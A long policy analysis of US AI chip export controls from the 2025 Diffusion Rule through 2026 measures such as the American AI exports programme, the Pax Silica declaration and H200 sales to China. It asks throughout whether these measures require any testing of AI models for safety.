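BIS kept its presumption that it would refuse license applications for China, Russia, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau. The remaining countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India, were placed in a middle group. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the size of this group at about 120 countries.

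BIS capped the middle group's purchases in total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the basic country cap as 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which implies about 15,800 TPP per chip. The last column of the table uses that rate.

| Route for a middle-group buyer | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
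|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, if the government gave assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 |
| Trusted-buyer status | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

Once a country had used up its allocation, BIS would refuse further ordinary licences. Trusted buyers had their own ceilings, and their purchases did not count against the country's allocation. BIS set those ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. A trusted company in Warsaw or Mumbai could therefore have built a very large data centre, but not one large enough for the most advanced models.

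American and allied cloud companies could apply for a universal version of the status, which covered data centres in any country without an arms embargo. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allies, and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Alper and Nellis of Reuters describe the aim as keeping much of the construction in the United States and routing most purchases through a handful of American cloud companies. Limits like these would have brought in some of the money that America could have gained by asking foreign buyers to invest there, though BIS did not ask any to do so.

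### The price of trusted status

BIS listed 19 guidelines for trusted buyers, on subjects ranging from their shareholders to the design of their server rooms. Most were demanding security conditions. Data centres had to meet the standard the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Core server areas could not have windows. Operators had to keep the weights of frontier models on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any interface with access to the weights. They also had to vet staff for past work with Chinese military and intelligence bodies.

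Trusted buyers had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, site by site, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. Companies from the middle group also had to hand over customer lists and explain how they could prove that the chips had not left the country, for instance by timing how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

The supply-chain terms served both security and strategic aims. A trusted buyer had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It also had to follow American restrictions on investment in Chinese technology as if it were an American company, and report all but the smallest Chinese shareholdings. US officials had privately gotten G42 to make a similar break with China, but BIS published these terms and offered them to any company that wanted the chips.

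BIS also asked for a credible plan to respect human rights, or a record of doing so, and barred uses that enabled censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. These conditions go further than the surveillance ban in Microsoft's deal with G42.

### How close "safety and security" came to safety

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), offered chips and models to buyers who would accept "certain safety and security mitigations". The rule itself refers to "robust security and safety standards". The 19 guidelines contain detailed security standards, but none requires a buyer to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities, build safeguards into it, or report dangerous behavior.

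Under the scheme, the US AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body, was to help determine which openly published model was the most powerful, so that BIS could leave weaker closed models uncontrolled. The institute had no role in examining the models that buyers trained on the chips.

The seventh guideline is the strongest candidate for a safety condition. A trusted buyer could not train a frontier model outside the United States and the 18 allies without permission from BIS. "Frontier" meant a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations and more capable than the best open one. The buyer could train an existing frontier model further if this took no more than a quarter of the operations used to train the original. BIS justified the limit partly by what the models might be able to do. It chose the threshold as a proxy for capability because government experts expected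 models above it to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

But the limit depended on where the training took place and who was doing it. A Japanese company could have trained a model in Osaka, without anyone testing it, that a Polish company was forbidden to train. BIS also ended the guidelines by stating that nothing in them prevented "intentional publication of model weights", so a trusted buyer could have published a dangerous model for anyone to download without breaking them. BIS allowed this because it knew of no open model trained above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Still, publication is the one deployment decision that a developer cannot take back. It seems fair to count the seventh guideline as half a safety condition, because it restricted development but did not require testing or limit release.

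BIS made a more interesting argument for safety in its explanation of the rule. It argued that spreading the largest clusters and the most advanced weights in stages would allow time to understand the risks of each generation and develop "safety mitigations" before the technology reached most of the world. A year's delay is useful if frontier developers spend it finding out how their models fail, but BIS did not require them to do so. It also did not require the middle group to adopt the resulting safeguards when it gained access.

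The controls on model weights had the same gap. BIS required a licence to send the weights of closed frontier models abroad, and presumed refusal if the recipient was headquartered outside the allied group. American and allied companies could store their weights in most countries if the facility met the security guidelines. The controls also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so a Polish developer could have needed BIS's permission to send its own model to a customer in India.

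BIS controlled model weights partly to protect the safeguards that developers had chosen to build in. It required no safeguards and put no new limits on selling access to the same models over the internet.

BIS reserved the right to add requirements for companies seeking the national version of the status, depending on the location and its risks. Officials could therefore have asked a Polish or Indian applicant for model evaluations without rewriting the rule. Microsoft and Google would not have faced that demand when they applied, because BIS had committed to imposing nothing beyond the 19 guidelines when it granted the universal status to American and allied companies.

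### The draft of March 2026

The Trump administration promised a much simpler replacement when it abandoned the Diffusion Rule. On 26 February 2026 Commerce sent a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on a blog that follows federal rulemaking, quotes the rule's official purpose, which was for BIS to repeal parts of the Diffusion Rule and issue "a more streamlined framework" for the secure deployment of American AI abroad.

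The draft was at least as broad in one respect. Companies would have needed permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Alper and Nellis, working from a document that Reuters had seen, reported requirements that rose with the number of chips:

- Installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could still need a licence. To be exempt, the exporter had to monitor the chips and the recipient had to use software that prevented them from being linked into a cluster.
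- For up to 100,000 chips, a foreign company needed government-to-government assurances, of the kind Saudi Arabia had already given.
- For up to 200,000, US export control officials might also visit.
- For 200,000 or more, the United States could require the foreign country to invest in American AI data centres or to give security guarantees.

Bloomberg, as relayed by TrendForce, described the last step differently. It reported that Washington would approve more than 200,000 chips only for allied countries that made strict security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure, at a ratio the draft did not specify. Reuters joined the two conditions with "or", so under its version a government could perhaps have obtained the chips with security promises alone. BIS never published the text, so outsiders cannot tell which version is correct. Bloomberg also counted in Nvidia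 GB300s, while Reuters referred only to chips, so it is unclear how the draft would have treated older or weaker models.

By both accounts, the 18 allies lost their exemption. TrendForce compared the top threshold with the plans of Nscale, a British company that intended to supply roughly 200,000 chips. A British company building at home could have received that many under the Diffusion Rule by signing a certification, but under the draft the British government might have had to negotiate over them.

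Saif Khan was a national security official under Biden before moving to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. He thought the draft could help the government stop chips being diverted to China and make the largest AI data centres more secure. But he told Reuters that the licence requirements were "overly broad" and that, by applying them to everyone, the administration seemed to want "negotiation leverage with allies" rather than security.

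The Commerce Department replied on X that it would not return to Biden's framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its Middle East agreements, under which Saudi Arabia and the UAE had promised to invest in the United States.

Khan's criticism needs one qualification, because the Diffusion Rule also required licences worldwide, and BIS used it as leverage when it offered to double a country's cap in return for assurances. But the Biden officials used that leverage to get protection for the chips, and they exempted the countries they already trusted to provide it. It is hard to see why a German or Japanese data centre would become a greater diversion risk in 2026, or how an investment in Texas would reduce that risk. Commerce did not really answer the criticism, because it had demanded investment in the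 Gulf deals it named as its model.

None of the reported terms concerned how a recipient developed, tested or deployed AI, and Reuters noted that the draft did not cover model weights. The closest to such a term was the software for small orders, which would have prevented buyers from joining the chips into a cluster. Chips that cannot be clustered are of little use for training a large model, so buyers would have accepted a technical limit on what they could build. BIS presumably wanted to stop smugglers from pooling many small shipments, but it was ready to make an exemption depend on how the chips worked after delivery, and a safety condition could use the same approach.

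### An order for 150,000 chips

Suppose that in March 2026 a Polish company wanted 150,000 GB300s for one site in Poland, partly to rent out and partly to train its own models. The Diffusion Rule set its caps in TPP rather than in number of chips, so comparing the two designs requires converting the order into TPP.

Nvidia advertises about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations per second for each GB300 processor, which works out at roughly 60,000 TPP, or nearly four H100s. On this estimate the order comes to 9 billion TPP. Trusted status would have allowed the company 1.9 billion in that quarter, and even the 2027 ceiling would have limited it to about 84,000 chips. If a GB300 were no faster than an H100, the order would still come to about 2.4 billion TPP. This is more than trusted status would have allowed that quarter, and ordinary licences could not have covered it either, because it is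 three times Poland's basic allocation and one and a half times the doubled one.

| | Diffusion Rule | March 2026 draft, as Reuters reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome for 150,000 GB300s | Too large for any route; about 32,000 possible in early 2026 with trusted status | Possible with a licence |
| Polish government | An arrangement with the United States | Assurances to the United States |
| Security | All the guidelines, with yearly outside assessment | Terms of the assurances unknown; US officials might visit |
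| Chinese suppliers and shareholders | End dependence on the suppliers, report the shareholdings | Nothing reported |
| Human rights | A record or credible plan, and a ban on abusive uses | Nothing reported |
| Training frontier models in Poland | Forbidden without BIS's permission | No limit reported |
| Investment in the United States | None | None below 200,000 chips |
| Model evaluations | None | Nothing reported |

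The entry on the Polish government is slightly uncertain for both designs. The Diffusion Rule's guidelines made a middle-group company eligible for trusted status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, but elsewhere in the rule BIS wrote only that assurances "may be sought". For the other design, Reuters reported assurances for orders of up to 100,000 chips and said that larger orders could "also" bring visits. The requirements probably accumulate, so an order of 150,000 chips would involve both.

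Under the Diffusion Rule, the Polish company could have got more computing power by building in several countries, each with a separate authorisation and ceiling. It could also have rented capacity from an American cloud company, which could put up to 7% of its own computing power in Poland. Renting would not have helped it train a frontier model, because the rule barred trusted cloud companies from renting computing power to middle-group companies for that purpose.

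The 2026 draft would therefore have been more lenient with the Polish company than the Diffusion Rule, which it was meant to replace, and stricter with a German one. Under the Diffusion Rule, a German company ordering the same 150,000 chips needed only a certification, while the draft would have treated the two companies alike. Either company would also have had a reason to stop just short of 200,000 chips. By Bloomberg's account, the threshold applied to all the chips a single company owned in one country, so splitting the purchase into smaller orders would not have avoided it.

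The Diffusion Rule was a stronger design for AI safety than the draft. It would have kept the Polish company from training the most capable models, while no reported provision of the draft would have restricted what the company trained. Neither would have required the company to test its models.

### Why neither lasted

BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule, and opponents used the time to oppose it. Nvidia, which stood to lose the most sales, had condemned the rule when BIS announced it, arguing that it would damage American competitiveness. The rule capped exports to about 120 countries, so many governments friendly to the United States had reason to object. The European Commission objected to the restrictions on some member states.

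Shortly before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Commerce repeated both objections, that the rule burdened American companies and that it damaged relations with countries placed in the second tier. But the change of president probably mattered at least as much. The new administration wanted to sell American technology widely and negotiate the terms itself, and a published formula with fixed caps left little to negotiate. No one forced the rule out over its security terms in particular, and G42 voluntarily adopted many similar controls.

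The reasons for dropping the 2026 draft are much less clear. Commerce withdrew it on 13 March, eight days after Reuters described its contents. The withdrawal notice gave no reason, and Commerce did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (Freifeld, 2026). An unnamed US official later told Freifeld that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) likewise cites an official who called the discussions preliminary. These descriptions do not fit well with Commerce's submission of the text as a final rule, normally the last stage before publication.

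Commerce may have withdrawn the draft because allies, chip companies or other departments objected to it, or because the reports gave opponents an early look at it. No public evidence favours one of these explanations over the others. The administration had spent ten months criticising one worldwide licence requirement before drafting another, so anyone who had agreed with its arguments against the first could use them against the second.

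BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule but did not repeal it, so the text stayed in the regulations. In August 2026, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations on a customs website, still included the guidelines for trusted buyers. For a year and a half, exporters relied on BIS's announcement to ship to most of the world.

BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted rented computing power for Chinese companies. The remaining licence requirements do not cover Poland, so a Polish company can order 150,000 GB300s for its own use without asking BIS.

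## The programme to export the whole American AI stack

The Trump administration wants customers such as that Polish company to buy more than chips from the United States. In July 2025, President Trump told the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" packages abroad (Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, Federal Register, 2025). A stack here means all the layers of a working AI service, from the processors to the software that a hospital or a tax office uses.

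Commerce gave the work to its International Trade Administration (ITA), which helps American companies sell abroad, while BIS still decides on export licences. Because the ITA offers its help to American sellers, its terms apply to them and affect foreign buyers only indirectly.

### What goes into a package

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to propose standing packages that officials could show to any foreign buyer. Applicants had to name a target market but did not need a customer. Each package had to cover five layers of the AI stack.

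| Layer | Contents | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | At least 51% American content by value normally satisfies the ITA |
| Data | Data pipelines and labelling systems | No member from a country of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | Americans must own at least 51% of the model's owner, with some exceptions |
| Security | Security and cybersecurity measures for the models and systems | The applicant describes the measures and the standards they meet |
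| Applications | Software for uses such as education, farming or defence | No member from a country of concern |

"Countries of concern" is a statutory list that includes China. The company leading the consortium must be American, with no foreign parent and some experience of selling abroad. Foreign companies can join, and in exceptional cases one of them can supply the models or most of the hardware, but only for a package sold in its own country. A closed French model could therefore be the main model in a package for France, but not in one for Morocco. The rule is looser for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A package for Morocco could include a French open-weight model if an American company deployed and supported it, but no package could include a Chinese one.

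A package that Commerce selects can receive introductions to foreign governments, priority review of its export licence applications and priority referral for federal finance. The order lists loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance among the financial tools. The ITA guarantees none of these benefits, and it says that selection does not guarantee a licence. Priority review may still be very valuable to companies that waited months for BIS to process their applications in 2025.

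The call places very few requirements on buyers. They can buy only some layers of the stack, and they do not have to invest in the United States or remove Chinese equipment as G42 did. But they cannot have a Chinese company install or maintain the package, and they must comply with any conditions BIS puts in the licence.

### Safety in the order and the call

Neither document requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, evaluate it before release, limit how customers deploy it or report incidents. The closest requirement is in the fourth layer, where applicants must describe their privacy and security measures and say which American cybersecurity standards, or comparable ones, those measures meet. The call names two National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publications on protecting information systems, but not NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which also covers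 harm a model can do without a security breach.

One could read "security" of AI models broadly enough to include making a chatbot resist users who try to talk it out of its safeguards. A consortium may offer that, but the call does not require it.

Without rewriting its call for proposals, Commerce could take safety into account, for example by favouring applicants that test their models, though there is no public sign that it has. It decides whether each package serves the national interest, without a scoring formula, and the factors it weighs include "other risk-mitigation considerations". CyberScoop observed that this wording appears to give officials wide latitude.

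The order calls for the worldwide adoption of American "governance models" along with American technology, which could include safety standards. But it also tells the State Department to encourage "pro-innovation" regulation in partner countries and to analyse foreign regulatory measures that might make American products less competitive. If a country made safety testing compulsory before release, American diplomats might treat its law as a trade barrier.

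### Packages chosen, buyers and money

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications. Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times as many as the department had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State Departments had too few staff for the work.

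On 16 November 2026, Commerce selected the first 33 consortia to offer full-stack packages (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which the administration now often uses in place of "AI". Salesforce, a business-software company, leads one of the consortia. Its package combines its own cloud and data-management software with AI agents that run on models from Salesforce and other developers. Commerce was due to open a second phase on 30 November, in which companies can seek support for a single foreign deal without offering all five layers of the stack.

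Stan's report names no foreign buyer that has picked a package and no federal money committed to one. Applicants did not need a buyer, and the ITA left financing to other agencies with their own rules, which makes both absences less damning. Still, on the public evidence, the programme had packages on offer by early December but had not sold any.

The largest recent commitment of chips came by another route, a deal with Qatar that the Commerce Department (2026) announced on 23 November. Commerce will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. QAI, Qatar's national AI company, can receive 100,000 of them, nearly three times what Commerce approved for G42 a year earlier. The other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The announcement describes "rigorous security requirements" covering physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identity,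 with BIS monitoring compliance, but it mentions no duty to test models. It also notes that Qatar agreed in May 2025 to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States.

### What Pax Silica's members promise

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate friendly governments across the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed its San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, did not sign.

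According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories pledged to identify and protect sensitive technology whose theft or illicit transfer could help a hostile actor, as well as infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They also called for stronger enforcement of their own protective policies and less dependence on concentrated suppliers. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes the declaration's language on economic coercion, non-market practices and unauthorised technology transfers, although the declaration does not name China.

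These are strategic and security promises. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the aim as combating the "unauthorised transfer or misuse" of technology, and "misuse" is about the closest the reported terms come to safety. The governments proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation" policy and one on security and resilience. The security and resilience group could take up model testing if its members wanted to.

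It is also unclear whether joining Pax Silica makes it easier for a country to get chips. Qatar got its chips eight days after signing. Singapore signed at the same ceremony, but a new BIS licence requirement for Singapore took effect four days later.

In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish from the records how much of that Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids, offering up to $50 million per award, for a system that would verify cargo cryptographically and speed up trusted shipments, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed a winner by mid-November.

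China's state-run Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). The grouping also has opponents in friendly countries. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines had protested against a proposed hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

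### The argument from market share

The policy's supporters believe that selling widely itself makes the United States more secure. The executive order says that worldwide adoption of American AI will "secure our continued technological dominance", and it sets a goal of reducing other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Commerce Department in *American AI Exports Program* (2025) that the effort could help the United States "cement its lead over China".

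The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that exports will bring influence because American standards for using and developing AI will spread with American technology and "determine the values and victors of the future". A ministry might, for instance, put its records on an American cloud while its engineers learn Nvidia's software and its contractors build on an American model. After five years, moving to Chinese suppliers would be slow and expensive, so the government would have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

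On this view, each condition gives the customer a reason to look elsewhere. In *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, Omaar (2025) urged Commerce on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation to make clear that the programme exists to expand exports and not to "gatekeep" them. Omaar also advised Commerce to avoid "values-based framing" and sell on economic and security benefits. Commerce did not entirely follow the advice about values. William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge of the ITA, said in a Commerce release that the programme would help build the world's AI infrastructure on American "technology, standards, and values".

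People usually assume that the customer's other option is Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. The ITA's call for proposals takes this competition into account by generally favouring proposals where the buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern.

Supporters accept some conditions. The America First Policy Institute, for example, wants "rigorous and consistent security rules" against diversion. Their reasoning also supports a safety argument that critics should take seriously. A ministry that adopts an American model benefits from whatever testing its developer did, and an exporter that loses the sale has no say over what the buyer does. But this helps only with buyers of models, because a buyer that wants chips to train its own model doesn't benefit from anyone else's testing.

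### Could buyers go to Huawei instead?

The argument holds only if Huawei has spare chips to export. In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and deliver most or all of them inside China. That September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

If all 300,000 chips in the Qatar deal are GB300s, they equal about 1.1 million H100s at the rate used for the Polish order, or roughly half a million a year until the end of 2028. Even if each Ascend 910C matched an H100, supplying Qatar alone would have taken most of Huawei's planned 2026 output of that chip, while China's own AI companies were waiting for the same chips. This suggests that in 2026 a large buyer could not credibly threaten to switch to Huawei. The comparison is rough because it uses planned production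 rather than the number of chips made or exported, and Huawei's output may be much larger by 2028.

Large buyers have gone along with American controls. The UAE waited months for its chips, and G42 volunteered extra verification. American officials, too, act as if customers are unlikely to leave. Three days after Commerce named its 33 consortia, BIS put new licence requirements on five sizeable markets and threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a worse place in the export control system. If buyers will accept such measures against diversion, a requirement to test models seems unlikely to drive them to Huawei.

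Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, broadly accept the aim of winning markets but warn that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. If they are right, the programme wins few customers away from China, and many of its buyers wanted American technology before anyone offered them a subsidised loan, so an exporter can ask more of them.

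The link between chips and influence is weaker than supporters suggest, because an Nvidia server runs a Chinese model as readily as an American one. The ITA excludes Chinese models from its packages, but it cannot stop a customer who buys only the hardware layer from running them.

The G42 executive's complaint about losing customers is some evidence for the supporters' prediction, though those customers did not necessarily go to Chinese rivals. The risk of losing sales to those rivals is probably greatest with small orders. If a government wants 2,000 chips to run a public-service chatbot, Huawei could supply them with a small fraction of its output, and the government might choose Huawei to avoid demanding evaluations. But a buyer of that size is also among the least likely to train a dangerous model, so an exporter could exempt it and still apply the conditions to the buyers whose models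 pose the most danger.

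## Sales to Chinese buyers, from revenue shares to limits on rented computing

Most governments that want large numbers of AI chips have to buy American ones, but China's government is building up its own chip industry and can tell Chinese companies not to buy from Nvidia. The Trump administration has still tried to get chips sold to those companies in return for a share of the revenue, first 15% and later 25%. In November 2026 it also restricted the computing power they rent in other countries. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so a safety condition on chips sold to them could matter more than one on sales to almost any other buyer.

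### A share of the revenue

Nvidia designed the H20 for China. When BIS tightened its limits in October 2023, the company cut the chip's computing speed to stay below them but kept its fast memory, which makes the H20 better suited to running models than to training them. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it still needed a licence for the H20. In July officials said they would grant the licences, and in August it emerged that, in return for them, Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. AMD would pay the same share on a comparable chip, the MI308. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had persuaded him to accept 15%.

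The payment has no clear security rationale. It would not change how much the H20 could help China's military, and if the chip wouldn't help, the administration had little reason to block it in April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that summer that it was better for Chinese developers to depend on American chips than to switch to Chinese ones. That argument, if correct, supports licensing the H20 with or without a payment.

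The administration never put the arrangement into a regulation. Nvidia told investors at the end of August that officials expected 15% or more of the revenue but had published no rule requiring it. There was also little revenue to share. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying them. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

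CNAS has proposed enforcing conditions through the chip itself. The regulator's complaint suggests that a buyer's government may treat any such mechanism as a reason to refuse the chip.

### How a tariff collects the 25%

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the revenue. Developers can train large models on the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20.

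This time the administration created a way to collect its share. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China would not normally pass through American customs. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains how two measures in January 2026 changed that. On 13 January BIS released its rule on H200-class sales to China, requiring an independent laboratory to test the chips before export. The testing must take place in the United States, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips not destined for the American supply chain.

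Suppose Nvidia sells a Chinese cloud company 10,000 H200s at $30,000 each. The chips go from Taiwan to an American laboratory for testing, then to China. Nvidia pays 25% of their declared value when they enter the United States, so the government receives $75 million if Nvidia declares the full $300 million. Nvidia would pay nothing to import the same chips for a large data centre in Texas, because the proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and several other domestic uses.

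The tariff covers two narrow bands of performance, one that includes the H200 and another that includes AMD's MI325X. The H20 is too slow for either. The tariff doesn't single out China, and Mayer Brown notes that a company bringing covered chips into the United States before selling them to any foreign customer will also pay. But a company selling H200s to a Saudi buyer can avoid the tariff by shipping them directly from Asia, while a company selling them to China has to pay it because the chips must go through the laboratory in the United States.

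Two unsettled details affect how much money the scheme would raise. Customs law normally refunds most of the duty on imported goods that later leave the country, so the government keeps the money only if it denies that refund. Pillsbury also says that the laboratory may test a representative sample from each batch. The laboratory chooses the sample, so the whole batch presumably has to be available to it. If the rest of the batch could stay in Taiwan, though, the tariff would raise very little.

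### Two legal objections

Lawyers have two main grounds for challenging these payments. The first is the Constitution's Export Clause: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied it strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court held that the government could not collect a harbour tax on exports because the charge rose with the value of the cargo rather than with the exporter's use of the harbour. A percentage of chip revenue has the same flaw, since it also rises with the value of the goods.

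The government's best defense of the H20 arrangement is that chips shipped straight from Asian factories to China never leave an American state. That defense isn't available for the H200, because its arrangement brings the chips to the United States first. But the Constitution allows duties on imports, and the government collects this one when the chips arrive. A challenger would have to persuade a court to treat it as a tax on exports. The exemptions would help the challenger, because they remove the main domestic uses, so the duty falls largely on chips that are about to leave the country.

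The second objection comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's licensing powers, which forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The 15% payment appears to be such a fee. Officials could call it a voluntary contract, but Nvidia and AMD agreed to it in order to get licences. The 25% charge is less vulnerable to this objection because it rests on a separate law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. However, it is hard to explain how importing an H200 threatens national security when the chip only spends a short time in an American laboratory on its way to China.

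Courts may never settle either question, because the companies best placed to sue are the ones that pay, and they would rather pay than lose the market.

A requirement to test models would raise neither objection, because it would bring the government no money. BIS would still have to tie the requirement to national security or foreign policy, the purposes for which Congress granted the licensing power. But it has already linked advanced models to weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage when explaining other rules. The administration therefore chose the kind of condition with the weakest legal footing over one that would be easier to defend.

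### What the January rule requires

Before January 2026, BIS refused applications to sell such chips to China by default. It now reviews them case by case if the chip falls below two performance limits and the exporter can certify a list of facts. The table draws on Mayer Brown, the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) and Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*.

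| Subject | What the exporter must show | What BIS learns about |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth | The chip |
| Testing | A qualified independent laboratory in the United States has confirmed the specifications | The chip |
| American supply | No delay for US customers, and no diversion of factory capacity that would serve them | The US market |
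| Volume | Shipments to China and Macau are at most 50% of those to US customers for the same product | The exporter's sales |
| Site | The buyer's physical security | The building |
| Customer screening | The buyer's procedures for keeping out barred users, and the names of remote users in eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran | The buyer's customers |
| Hosted AI services | No undisclosed transfer of model weights, and no access by barred parties to algorithms trained on the chips | Who receives the models |

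Nothing in the last column concerns what a model can do. The laboratory checks that Nvidia has not shipped a chip faster than the licence allows by testing its processing performance, memory bandwidth and capacity, power consumption, and the speed of its connections to other chips. The Chinese company could use a chip that passes every test to train a model that gives detailed help with a nerve agent, and BIS would have no reason under these certifications to find out.

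The rule contains most of what an outside test of models would need. BIS requires that the laboratory be qualified, meet conflict-of-interest requirements, and not be controlled by any entity headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The laboratory also picks its own samples. Safety researchers who propose outside evaluations of AI models ask for much the same independence. BIS was willing to delay billions of dollars in sales for an independent test, so it evidently does not object to third-party testing in principle.

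The American supply terms protect American buyers from shortages. They also limit the total sold to China, though perhaps not by much. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send 200,000 to China. That ceiling started high, though it is unlikely to rise much because American companies have been moving to newer chips. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), an article from a data-centre services company, relays a CNAS analysis that found 850,000 H200s would be roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, measured in H200 equivalents. CNAS judged that number enough to train models at least as good as the leading American ones of the time.

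### What China bought

Confirmed sales are tiny by comparison. Mayer Brown cites reports that, within days of the January rule, Chinese customs temporarily stopped clearing H200s, and officials summoned domestic companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. In late February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities for Chinese customers, but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Later deliveries are hard to confirm because BIS keeps individual licences confidential.

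Beijing's order to buy only when necessary fits a policy of reserving demand for Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. The 25% charge probably wasn't the objection, because Beijing had also discouraged purchases of the H20, which carried a lower charge. Chinese companies were keener on American chips and rented them abroad. Large numbers also reached China illegally. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the Middle East Institute's rate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, that is about 750,000 chips, not far below the number CNAS considered. The conversion is rough, because older chips use less power each.

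This split affects how much an exporter can ask for. The United States has little leverage over the Chinese government, which turned down chips that came with no safety terms. It has more leverage over Chinese companies that need computing power and get it outside China, where Chinese customs has no authority.

### The limit on rented computing

BIS has required a licence for sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since November 2023, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). But those subsidiaries could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre without a licence. Renting also let them easily avoid the administration's own terms for selling to China, because they paid no tariff, did not have to wait for laboratory testing and did not count towards the volume cap.

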